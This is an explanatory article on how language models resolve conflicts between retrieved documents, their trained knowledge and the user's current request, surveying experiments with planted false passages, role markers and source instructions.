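# How language models weigh retrieved context against the user's present request

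## What a model reads before it answers, and how the sources can conflict

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Training on a very large body of writing leaves facts in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These facts are its parametric knowledge, and the model can state many of them when given only a question. In most assistants, the software around the model also places other text in the prompt, such as web pages, files from a company archive, the output of a calculator, or notes saved from earlier conversations. This added text, which is not in the user's current message, is called retrieved context. The present request is what the user asks for in the current message, including any instruction about which source to use.

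Usually the three sources agree, and it makes no difference which of them an answer came from. Sometimes they conflict, as when a web page gives a different date for an event than the one the model learned, or a saved note calls for one language and the user has just asked for another. The model still produces an answer, which depends partly on the form in which the material arrives.

### One prompt from start to finish

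Suppose a tourist asks a chat assistant, "How late is the museum open on Thursday? Please answer in English." That message is a small part of what the model reads. A system message comes before it, in which the company running the assistant gives standing instructions and background, such as today's date. The software may add a stored memory, perhaps that this user likes replies in French. The prompt also contains the earlier turns of the conversation, a question from that morning about Tuesday and the model's reply, along with two passages about opening hours that a search tool returned.

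Every message has a role. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three traditional roles: system, user, and assistant, which is for the model's own messages. Newer formats have more. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a developer role for the programmer building on the model and a tool role for tool output. Retrieved text has no fixed role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which presents a notation for how prompts are built, allows tool results under either the tool role or the user role. The same search result can therefore reach one model as tool output and another as if the user had typed it.

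The chat template, a short piece of code, then joins the messages together. For each message, it writes an opening marker, the name of the role, the text, and a closing marker. It ends by opening an empty assistant message, and the model continues from there. Lambert shows with worked examples that the result is one flat sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 entries, a few of which serve as markers. The sequence omits some earlier text. OpenAI tells developers to delete the reasoning traces of past turns, which are the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, so the model's input includes its earlier conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

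There is no separate channel for documents or memories. Only the markers and the text's wording and position distinguish the museum's web page from the tourist's question.

Role markers can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that carry no meaning of their own. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted an error such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit the work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, as calculator output, or as a stored memory inside a system message. They then counted how often the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never did so when the error appeared only in its own reasoning. With the added copy, it did so in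 87% of cases when the copy was labelled as a memory, 60% when it was a user message and 3% when it was calculator output. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 17% of cases without the copy, 70% with the memory label and 43% with either of the other two.

The best label varied with the model and the type of problem. It made a significant difference in ten of twelve combinations of model and problem type, which covered nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Each combination had only 30 problems, so the percentages are rough. Part of the gain comes from setting the claim apart at all, since for Qwen2.5-72B, brackets or tags that named no role produced some of it. Models that failed to flag the error often still reached the right final answer.

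Models distinguish some roles more sharply than others. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message, changing only the role marking. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the internal state for the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of those 13, including Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-120b, could also report which messages were their own. In these seven, the assistant label shifted next-token predictions by a median of about five times as much as a switch between user and system. So the clearest boundary, in models that have one, is between the model's own text and all other text, including both documents and the user's messages.

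Post-training can also teach models to use cruder cues than the marker. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models that had to keep a trusted system message apart from untrusted user text relied on two shortcuts: the type of task the text resembled and how close it was to the start of the prompt.

### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes an update from that vector and adds it back, so what an early layer contributed remains available to later ones. This running vector is called the residual stream. In gpt-oss-120b it has 2,880 numbers and passes through 36 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, selects an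 entry, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

The first of a layer's two parts is a set of attention heads, the only components that move information between tokens. Each head scores the earlier tokens by relevance to the current one and copies information from those that score high. This is how the closing time on a web page gets into the answer. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b has 64 heads in each layer. The heads in every other layer reach back only 128 tokens, while those in the remaining layers can cover a prompt of up to 131,072 tokens. A passage far up the prompt can therefore directly affect the answer only through half of the layers.

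The second part of the layer works on each token's vector separately and holds about 98% of this model's parameters. The evidence does not clearly support a division in which attention heads fetch from the context and this second part supplies parametric knowledge. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports experiments in which removing most of the neurons under study from the second part barely changed the predictions. Augenstein suspects that the attention weights store knowledge too.

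The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text, and the resulting model does little else but continue it. Lambert gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training teaches the model to answer. Developers first train it on example conversations in the chat format, then on people's preferences between rival answers, and then on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The model also learns to use role markers during post-training, because before then it has special tokens for little more than the beginning and end of a text. Post-training can therefore give two models with the same store of facts different habits about when to use a document.

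### Why systems retrieve text at all

A model's parametric knowledge stops at a cutoff date, which for the gpt-oss models is June 2024. In the sample prompt in OpenAI's model card, the current date is 28 June 2025 and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, which the model's parameters don't contain. The parameters also lack facts that were private, or so rare in the training text that the model never learned them.

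Retrieval-augmented generation is the common remedy for outdated knowledge. The system turns the request into a search, fetches the best-matching passages from the web or a database, and adds them to the prompt. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) compare retrieval with two ways of changing the model itself. Editing individual facts in the parameters can make the model's knowledge inconsistent, while further training on new text takes a lot of computing power and can erase older knowledge. Retrieval avoids both problems by leaving the parameters unchanged, but the outdated fact then remains in them while its replacement appears in the prompt. Xu and colleagues regard some conflict as inevitable with retrieval.

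Augenstein reports that such conflicts were rare in a collection of real claims and real web evidence, and that artificial test sets overstate the effect of these conflicts. Most experiments use artificial test sets because researchers need to know exactly what contradicts what.

### Facts and instructions

Two kinds of conflict can arise in the tourist's prompt. One is over a fact. A retrieved passage might give Lyon as the capital of France when the model learned Paris. Evidence settles this kind of conflict, including how reliable and recent the passage is and how well it fits with everything else. The other is over instructions. The passage might contain the line "reply in French" when the user asked for English. The right response then depends on whose wishes the assistant ought to carry out, rather than on evidence. Developers train models on a ranking of roles for such cases, usually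 with documents and tool outputs at or near the bottom.

A source can be reliable about facts without having authority over how the model responds, and the reverse is also true. The museum's own website is about the best evidence available for its opening hours, but it shouldn't determine the language of the reply. That choice belongs to the tourist, who may be wrong about the hours. A model that assigned each source a single level of trust would get either the hours or the language wrong.

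Some text serves as both information and instruction. The stored note that the user likes French records a fact about the user and also works as a standing instruction to reply in French. A request for English overrides that instruction for one reply without making the note false. A source instruction, such as "use only the document", also determines which fact the answer will contain. If the model then writes "Lyon", it may have accepted the document's claim as true, or it may have reported the claim because the user wanted to know what the document contained. The answer is the same in both cases, so it is poor evidence of which one occurred.

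### Three places where facts can disagree

Xu and colleagues sort factual conflicts by where the two claims are located. In their names for the types, "memory" means the model's parameters, not notes stored about a user.

Context-memory conflict occurs when something in the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as with Lyon and Paris. The survey identifies two main causes. Either the world has changed since training and the context is right, or the context contains accidental or planted misinformation and the parameters are right. The two cases look the same to the model, since in each a passage contradicts what it learned. Xu and colleagues complain that many proposed remedies have opposite aims because their designers considered only one of the causes.

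Inter-context conflict occurs when retrieved passages disagree with each other. One search result might list a museum's Thursday closing time as six and another as nine, perhaps because one is from last year. Even a model with no parametric knowledge of the museum's hours faces a choice between the two.

Intra-memory conflict is a conflict within a model's parameters, and it shows when the model answers the same question differently after the question is reworded. Contradictory training text or earlier edits to stored facts can cause it, and randomness in token selection makes it worse. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint, and expects temporal and disputable facts to leave competing versions in the parameters.

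This third type makes the first harder to study. To show that a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, researchers must first establish what that knowledge is, normally by asking the question without the document and recording the closed-book answer. If that answer changes with the phrasing, there is no settled knowledge for the document to contradict. Stored knowledge also differs between models, so a passage that creates a conflict for one may only give another new information.

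A retrieved passage can also look relevant but answer a different question. This case fits none of the types above, because the passage is neither false nor in contradiction with anything else. A search for the museum may return the hours of another museum with the same name, or the hours for Thursdays in winter. *ConflictBank* (2024), a large set of test questions, lists words with several meanings and updated facts among the real-world causes of conflict. Stored memories can mislead in the same way. A note that the user has a six-year-old may be true, but it doesn't help when the user asks the ticket price for two adults. Xu and colleagues take a rule from earlier work that the model should give priority to context that bears on the task and otherwise fall back on parametric knowledge. Applying this rule requires judging relevance first, and similar wording is a poor guide because it is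 the reason the misleading passage was retrieved.

### Why no fixed rule works

A model that always trusted the document would fail on the passage about Lyon, and anyone who can edit a web page could change its answers. If it instead always relied on what it learned in training, it would give an outdated answer when a user asked who holds an office that changed hands after training ended, even with a correct, retrieved news report in the prompt.

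Which source a model should use depends on the request as well as on which source is more accurate. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an opinion article from a newspaper. If a user pastes in such an article and asks for its main argument, the answer should follow the article completely, mistakes included, because a summary that quietly corrects the writer is a bad summary. If the user then asks what critics might reply, the model needs facts and arguments from outside the article, even though the article is still in its context and presents its conclusions as settled. Answering the second question from the article alone would be context overreliance, which means using context where the request, or better knowledge, calls for setting it aside.

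Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) test this dependence on the request in *Task Matters*. They keep the underlying facts fixed and vary what the task needs: copying a sentence from a passage, answering from the passage alone, answering from parametric knowledge despite a distracting passage, or presenting both views. One of their passages attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a witch's dance party. A model should copy out that sentence when asked to, but it should not offer the claim as astronomy. Researchers often report a context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which a model gives the answer found in the context. The ideal rate is 100% for the copying task and zero for the task that requires parametric knowledge.

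## Experiments that set a document against what the model knows

To measure a context-following rate, researchers usually create conflicts between a passage and the model's closed-book answer. They first get that answer, then write or edit a passage to support a different one, place it before the same question and ask again. The model may switch to the passage's answer, keep its closed-book answer, or respond in some other way, such as with a third answer or a refusal.

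Some replies match neither the passage nor the model's closed-book answer, so a model that follows passages less often doesn't necessarily keep its own answers more often. Many studies leave these replies out and report a memorization ratio, which is the number of kept answers divided by the total number of kept answers and switches to the passage's answer. If the closed-book answer was only a guess, a model that drops it hasn't overridden any knowledge.

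### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, their program replaced only "Germany" with "Taiwan". They then asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War. The main model was T5, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions from a retrieved passage. A version fine-tuned on questions from Google searches rarely gave the swapped-in name in more than half of cases. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version fine-tuned on questions about news did so in up to 75%.

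Later papers cite this result as evidence that models prefer what they learned in training, but the preference depended heavily on what the model had seen during fine-tuning. For the version trained on search questions, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had come up in training, and 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage, and did not test whether it could answer them without the passage. It may therefore have had no stored answer to the questions with unfamiliar answers.

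Many replies matched neither the original answer nor the substituted one. For example, the model was asked what "El Pollo Loco" means and given a passage in which "Chile" had replaced "The Crazy Chicken". It answered "the oiled bird". Larger models returned to the original answer more often. On familiar questions, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio was also higher for models fine-tuned with passages less relevant to the questions, meaning that these models relied less on the passage they were given.

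Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that the swaps were part of the problem, because the text around a swapped name still contains clues to the original. One of their edited passages described London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write a complete new passage for each false answer and used a separate model to check that the passage supported it. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, PaLM2 and Llama2-70B, on two sets of questions. The main set was PopQA, which asks for facts such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. They also dropped questions on which a model changed its closed-book answer after rereading its own explanation for it. This removed between 2% and 17% of the PopQA cases, depending on the model.

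The models, especially the three commercial ones, tended to keep their own answers when given passages with swapped names, but mostly switched when given fluent passages. When Xie and colleagues supplied two false passages and none supporting the closed-book answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2. Both tests used the same models, so the kind of passage made a large difference, and newer models alone can't explain the disagreement with the 2021 result.

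It is less clear whether the fluent passages worked because they read smoothly or because they argued for their claims. The passage naming Néma as the capital of France, for example, cited a government website and a royal palace. In a further test, ChatGPT was given a false passage alongside one supporting its own answer, and it chose the false answer 56.7% of the time. When the false passage was cut to the bare answer, that share fell to 18.8%. Cutting the other passage to the answer ChatGPT gave without any passages made almost no difference. Supporting detail seems to be necessary for a claim that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, but not for one that agrees with it.

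The instructions also complicate the results, because Xie and colleagues told the models to answer from the information given. A model that switched its answer may have been following that instruction without accepting the document's claim, so the high following rates are weaker evidence of belief than they first appear.

Adding a passage that supported the model's own answer changed the result. With one passage for each answer, GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 65.4%, and it was still 50.3% with two passages against the model's answer and one for it. For the most famous subjects, the ratio reached about 80% with one passage each. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It isn't always a fault, since parametric knowledge is some evidence about which of two conflicting passages is right. Sensitivity to order is harder to defend. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage for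 its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came last, while GPT-4's barely changed.

### Confidence and distance from the truth

Most of these experiments count how often a model switches its answer, which doesn't show whether switching was a mistake. If every passage in a test is false, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring all of them. Wu, Wu and Zou, in *ClashEval* (2024), avoided this by including cases where the passage was right and the model's closed-book answer was wrong. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real source text, and then altered the answer in the text by controlled amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved dates by up to a century. They also changed names by increasing degrees, replacing "Bob Green" with "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

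The six models tested were good at accepting corrections, giving the passage's answer in 79% to 90% of cases when only the passage was right. They were much worse at rejecting errors. When only the model's closed-book answer was right, GPT-4o switched to the passage's false answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the six, did so 31.3% of the time. GPT-4o ranked above Claude 3 Opus on a popular general ranking at the time, so general ability did not predict resistance.

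The further the altered value lay from the correct one, the less often the models adopted it, so a model is more likely to accept a slightly wrong dose than one that is ten times too high. Longpre and colleagues found a similar result for an extreme case in their earlier name-swapping experiments. When they replaced a date or number with a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set.

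The other was confidence, which Wu and colleagues measured as the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its closed-book answer. They could do this for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. For each 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. On some subjects, even a model that was very confident in its answer was only slightly less likely to follow the passage.

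A model's confidence can still help choose between answers. Wu and colleagues generated one answer with the passage and one without, ranked each by probability against other answers produced the same way, and kept the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected correct passages more often.

### Five recent models and a one-sentence document

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on five newer models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 450 PopQA questions, split into three equal groups by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Each "document" was a single sentence giving a wrong answer of the right type. One named an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE as the father of the US politician Rand Paul.

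In the first condition, the contradicting sentence came directly before the question in the user's message. In the second, the conversation already contained the question alone and the model's closed-book answer, and a new user message then gave the contradicting sentence and repeated the question.

| Model | Correct closed-book answers | Followed sentence alone | Followed after own answer | Same, least famous third | Same, most famous third |
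|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it nearly every time, however famous the subject. When they gave their own answer first, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed it about 14 percentage points less often, with most of the drop on famous facts, while Gemini hardly changed. In discussing safety, Jeripity Venkata writes that GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 94.6% of the time even on famous facts, but that figure is for the least famous third, and the correct figure for famous facts is 71.0%.

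The models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly in the closed-book test, so in many cases the sentence replaced an error or a guess. But in the first condition, GPT-5.5 and Claude also gave up nearly all their correct answers. GPT-5.5 had answered 279 of the 450 questions correctly without the sentence and failed to follow it on only 7, so it gave up at least 272 correct answers. By the same arithmetic, Claude gave up at least 230 of 234. These figures depend on the scoring, which searched each reply for the two names. Jeripity Venkata lists no category for a reply that mentions both, such as one that reports the sentence's claim and then corrects it.

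The doubt is more serious for the effect of fame, because models are more likely to know famous facts. They may have followed the sentence more often on obscure subjects because they knew less about them. Jeripity Venkata compared cases with correct and incorrect closed-book answers only in another version of the test, in which the user's message quoted the model's answer back to it. In that version, Llama followed the sentence in 56.6% of cases when its own answer had been correct and 83.0% when it had been wrong. GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical, at 98.2% and 98.3%, but it also showed no effect of fame in that version.

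The second condition also differed from the first in its wording, because the new user message began with "New source disagrees", which alerts the model to a conflict. The lower rates could come from the model's earlier answer, this warning, or both. Jeripity Venkata attributes them to the structure of the conversation, arguing that nothing else changed between the two-turn version and the one that quoted the answer back. But the warning appeared only in the two-turn version, so that comparison doesn't rule it out as a cause.

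DeepSeek's large drop comes partly from responses that gave neither candidate answer. These made up 25.5% of cases after it had given its own answer, and it kept its closed-book answer in only about a fifth. All five models also saw the contradicting sentence as ordinary text in the user's message, not marked as a document, so they may have treated it as the user's own claim. In a further condition, the request named the source to use, which moved most of the rates much further than the earlier answer did.

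To reconcile the older studies, Jeripity Venkata attributes a 49-point gap between the 2021 and 2023 results to the quality of the passages. The 49 points come from subtracting the 47% rate at which models kept their answers in one study from the 96% rate at which they followed the passage in the other. If 47% kept their answers, at most 53% followed the passage, so the gap in following was at least 43 points. The 47% is also hard to match with the rates that Longpre and colleagues give in their text. The references also contain errors. One entry under Augenstein's name carries the identifier of the paper by Xie and colleagues, so one of the four contradictions that the framework resolves appears to be between a paper and itself. The direct comparison of swapped and fluent passages on the same models better supports the explanation by passage quality.

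### Fame, training data and the form of the question

Models might treat famous and obscure facts differently because of the text they were trained on. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They controlled every document, so they could change one property of the data at a time and test the result. They measured whether a model could recall a person's details, whether it could read a new person's details from a passage, and what it did when a passage contradicted its training.

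When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from context. When documents repeated each person's details in different words, it learned to do both, and in a conflict it followed the passage even when it had high confidence in its own answer. Repetition had made copying from earlier text a dependable strategy. Kim and colleagues then made 1% of the details in the first mention disagree with the later one. As training went on, the model came to favor its own knowledge over the passage.

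That model's accuracy in reading about unfamiliar people had dropped to 31.5%, apparently because it could answer most training examples from memory and rarely needed to read. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when the training data mentioned a few people very often and most people rarely, as real text does. When a passage conflicted with what it had learned, this model came to rely on its own knowledge about the most frequent people but kept following the passage about the rarest, even in some cases where it could recall the right answer. In these small models, this pattern required both the uneven frequencies and the 1% of errors in the earlier text.

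Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, also followed the context early on and its own knowledge later. By the end of the first stage of training, it kept its own answer in 86.8% of conflicts and followed the context in 5.3%. After post-training on a set of instructions and replies, it kept its own answer in 18.3% and followed the context in 77.7%. Olmo-7B also switched to following the context more often, though its two rates were closer together before post-training. The change after post-training could help explain why models tuned as assistants follow documents so readily.

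Post-training doesn't always have that effect. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, tested 31 open models from four families with prompts that first state a false fact, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask for the true one. On average across six kinds of fact, post-training made Qwen3 models keep their own answers 12.7 percentage points less often. Compared with the Ministral-3 versions without post-training, the Instruct versions kept their own answers 20.9 points more often and the Reasoning versions 5.0 points less often. The effect evidently depends on what the post-training data reward, and developers choose different data.

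The effect of a country's fame also varied between models. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated how common each country's name is in ordinary text and found the expected pattern in 17 of the 31 models, but it disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that these models trained on so much text that they firmly store even the capitals of rarely mentioned countries. Another is that general word frequencies poorly approximate those in the models' training data, which is not public.

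Larger models kept their own answers more often, as in the 2021 study, but this is partly because the smaller ones know so little. Without a document, the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name the author of any book in the test, so a low memorization rate on those questions is a sign of missing knowledge. The prompts created a real conflict only where closed-book recall was high, as with capitals and official languages.

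How often a fact changes may affect a model's resistance to false passages, separately from how famous the subject is. Augenstein reports that, counterintuitively, false passages moved models more on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly. In an analysis of the 450 PopQA questions, Jeripity Venkata found that page views predicted resistance, but the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry did not. The two results needn't conflict, because PopQA mostly asks about stable facts, such as a book's author, and the edit count covers the whole entry, including details unrelated to the question.

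The largest effects in the 2026 tests by Fouilhé and colleagues came from features that should hardly matter. They compared a plain question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" and with other phrasings. With the same model and false statement, the share of answers the model kept changed by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives a maximum of 80). Inserting a short paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered the rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models.

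This result also qualifies the earlier explanation based on coherence. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points, which supports the 2023 finding. In the Pythia models, however, irrelevant prose of similar length raised it by about as much, so part of a fluent passage's advantage in those models may come from the extra text. A context-following rate measured with one question format depends on both the model and the format.

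### Passages that a search returned

Placing a false sentence before a question is a simple way to simulate retrieval. Real search results are longer, mostly accurate, often only partly relevant, and likely to mention several candidate answers. Some findings from the simpler experiments also hold for real search results.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which the model's closed-book answer was wrong and a real document could correct it. The models more often failed to update their answer when the wrong answer also appeared in the document. For Llama2-7B, the increase was between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. The effect was statistically significant for all three models on all six sets. Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they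 supplied a passage supporting each answer, but here a mention of the wrong answer was enough, and the effect was modest.

The effect of assertive wording seems not to carry over from controlled tests to real documents. Hagström and colleagues (2025) studied this with DRUID, a set of real claims paired with evidence from the web. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, confident phrasing makes models follow a passage more in controlled tests, but in real documents it had almost no correlation with how much they used the passage. Jeripity Venkata also cites them for the broader finding that results from artificial conflicts do not reliably transfer to real retrieval. The rates at which models follow context in the lab are therefore poor estimates of how often a deployed assistant will adopt a false claim, which also depends on how often the search returns one.

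*Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia rather than planted false documents. The models answered 1,500 questions from three existing datasets, with between 5 and 100 passages per question, presented in three different orders. Another model judged whether each answer was correct. One measure, the no-degradation rate, is the share of cases in which a model's answer with the passages was at least as good as its answer without them. The other measures track whether answers get worse as passages are added and whether they change with the order of the passages.

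All the models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues contrast these results with the weak robustness seen in tests with invented documents. Document order mattered little on average, unlike in the 2023 experiment, though the best order still varied from question to question. The two tests used different models and different documents, so either could explain the improvement.

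The no-degradation rate is a lenient measure, however. A model whose closed-book answer was wrong can't do worse with documents, so every such question raises its rate. Some larger models had lower rates than smaller ones because they knew more, which left more correct answers that documents could change. Mistral Large lost a correct closed-book answer in about 14% of cases when given retrieved passages, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. These passages were ordinary search results, with nothing false planted in them. Xie and colleagues had seen a similar effect from single irrelevant passages in the laboratory. When they gave ChatGPT one unrelated passage and no relevant one, it picked its own closed-book answer only 9.8% of the time and mostly chose "uncertain".

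Cao and colleagues also tried putting the closed-book answer in the prompt as a draft, alongside the retrieved passages. Models then lost fewer correct answers, and their results varied less. The two-turn experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude found an effect in the same direction, though here the models were not told of any disagreement. The draft also limited the models' maximum gain from retrieval.

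## Experiments that change the user's instruction and keep the document

Most conflict experiments either don't tell the model which source to use or give the same instruction throughout, so they can't separate a model's trust in a passage from its compliance with the request. A few studies keep the passage fixed and change what the user asks the model to do with it.

### One sentence under two instructions

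Jeripity Venkata put 100 PopQA questions to the same five models twice, each time with a false sentence labelled as a document. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document and to use no prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge instead and warned that the document might contain errors.

The paper's example asks who directed the film *Supercock*. Gus Trikonis directed it, but the document names David Nutter. The right reply to the first prompt is "David Nutter", because the user has asked for the document's answer. The right reply to the second, which tells the model to use its own knowledge, is "Gus Trikonis". Under the second instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the trained answer in 92.4% of its replies to the whole set of questions, counting only replies that matched the trained answer or the document's. Jeripity Venkata describes this figure as how often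 Claude answered "Gus Trikonis", but it can't be a rate for that question, because Claude received each question only once under each instruction.

Under the document-only instruction, all five models gave the document's answer in every reply that contained either candidate answer. The table shows the results for the other instruction. The percentages leave out replies that matched neither candidate, but the paper's breakdown by fame includes them, so readers can work out the counts by combining the two.

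| Model | Followed the document | Document's answer, of 100 | Trained answer, of 100 | Neither, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini avoided the document's answer almost as reliably as GPT-5.5, but it gave the answer it learned in training in fewer than half of its replies. Replies scored as "neither" can include refusals, other answers, and correct short surnames that the scoring missed. So an instruction to use parametric knowledge can stop a model from using the document without making it produce the stored fact.

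With no instruction, four of the five models already followed the sentence nearly every time, and the fifth, Llama, usually did, so the document-only instruction could change little. Most of the difference between the two prompts therefore comes from the instruction to use parametric knowledge.

The questions on which models still followed the document were mostly about obscure subjects. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini each followed it on 4 of the 34 questions in the least famous third, and on at most 1 of 33 in the most famous third. Between the same two groups, DeepSeek's count fell from 26 to 13 and Llama's from 19 to 9. In some of these failures, the model may not have known the answer and had only the document's to give, though it would have been better to admit ignorance.

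Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study and says other effects moved the rates by 1 to 31 percentage points. That range omits DeepSeek's 43-point fall when the model had first given its own answer. Among replies in those two-turn cases that matched one of the two candidates, DeepSeek followed the sentence about 72% of the time, almost the same as the 70.8% when it was instructed to use its own knowledge. The instruction did have the larger effect for the other four models.

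The second prompt combines an instruction with a warning, and no condition used either alone. Telling a model that a document may contain errors could lower its context-following rate even if the user named no source. The result still shows that a request can override the default in some models, but not that the words "use your own knowledge" would be enough. Jeripity Venkata suggests that system prompts telling models to check unverified claims against their own knowledge might partly protect against planted text, but has not tested this against an attacker.

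### Tasks that need different knowledge

Sun and colleagues used fuller passages and first checked which answers each model accepted. They started from questions for which existing datasets list at least two acceptable answers. They asked each model, in several phrasings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the rest. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B and 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

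Each question came with three main kinds of passage. The first supported the model's answer, and the second plausibly contradicted it by supporting a different one. Both came from the original dataset. For example, if the model answers "fishing" when asked for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, the plausible contradiction is a passage about residents working in IT, medicine and engineering. For the third kind, GPT-4o rewrote the material into an implausible contradiction, such as the US Navy adopting the Whitehead torpedo in 1752.

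The questions then became the tasks described earlier, from copying a sentence to presenting both views. All but the copying task used multiple choice. In one of the two tasks that name a single source, the prompt told the model to answer strictly from the passage. In the other, it told the model to ignore everything provided and answer from its own belief. The task of presenting both views had two versions, one that combined a passage with the model's own knowledge and one that used two conflicting passages. In the own-belief task, the "correct" answer is the one the model accepted during screening, whether or not it is true.

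The table gives exact-match accuracy, in percent, for the five open models on the two tasks that name a single source.

| Model | Passage only: agrees | Passage only: plausible conflict | Passage only: implausible conflict | Own belief: agrees | Own belief: plausible conflict | Own belief: implausible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
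| OLMo2-7B | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

Neither instruction fully kept models from using the source they were told to exclude. Models did worse when the passage contradicted their belief, whether they were told to use only the passage or to ignore it. The comparison within each row is more reliable than the absolute scores. OLMo2-13B scored only 25.9% when it had to answer from a passage it already agreed with, so something other than conflict was causing errors.

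Parametric knowledge hardly interferes, however, when a task such as copying requires no judgment about what is true. All five open models copied at least as accurately from implausible passages as from passages that matched their parametric knowledge. Mistral-7B's F1 score, which gives partial credit, rose from 76.7 on the matching passages to 85.2 on the implausible ones.

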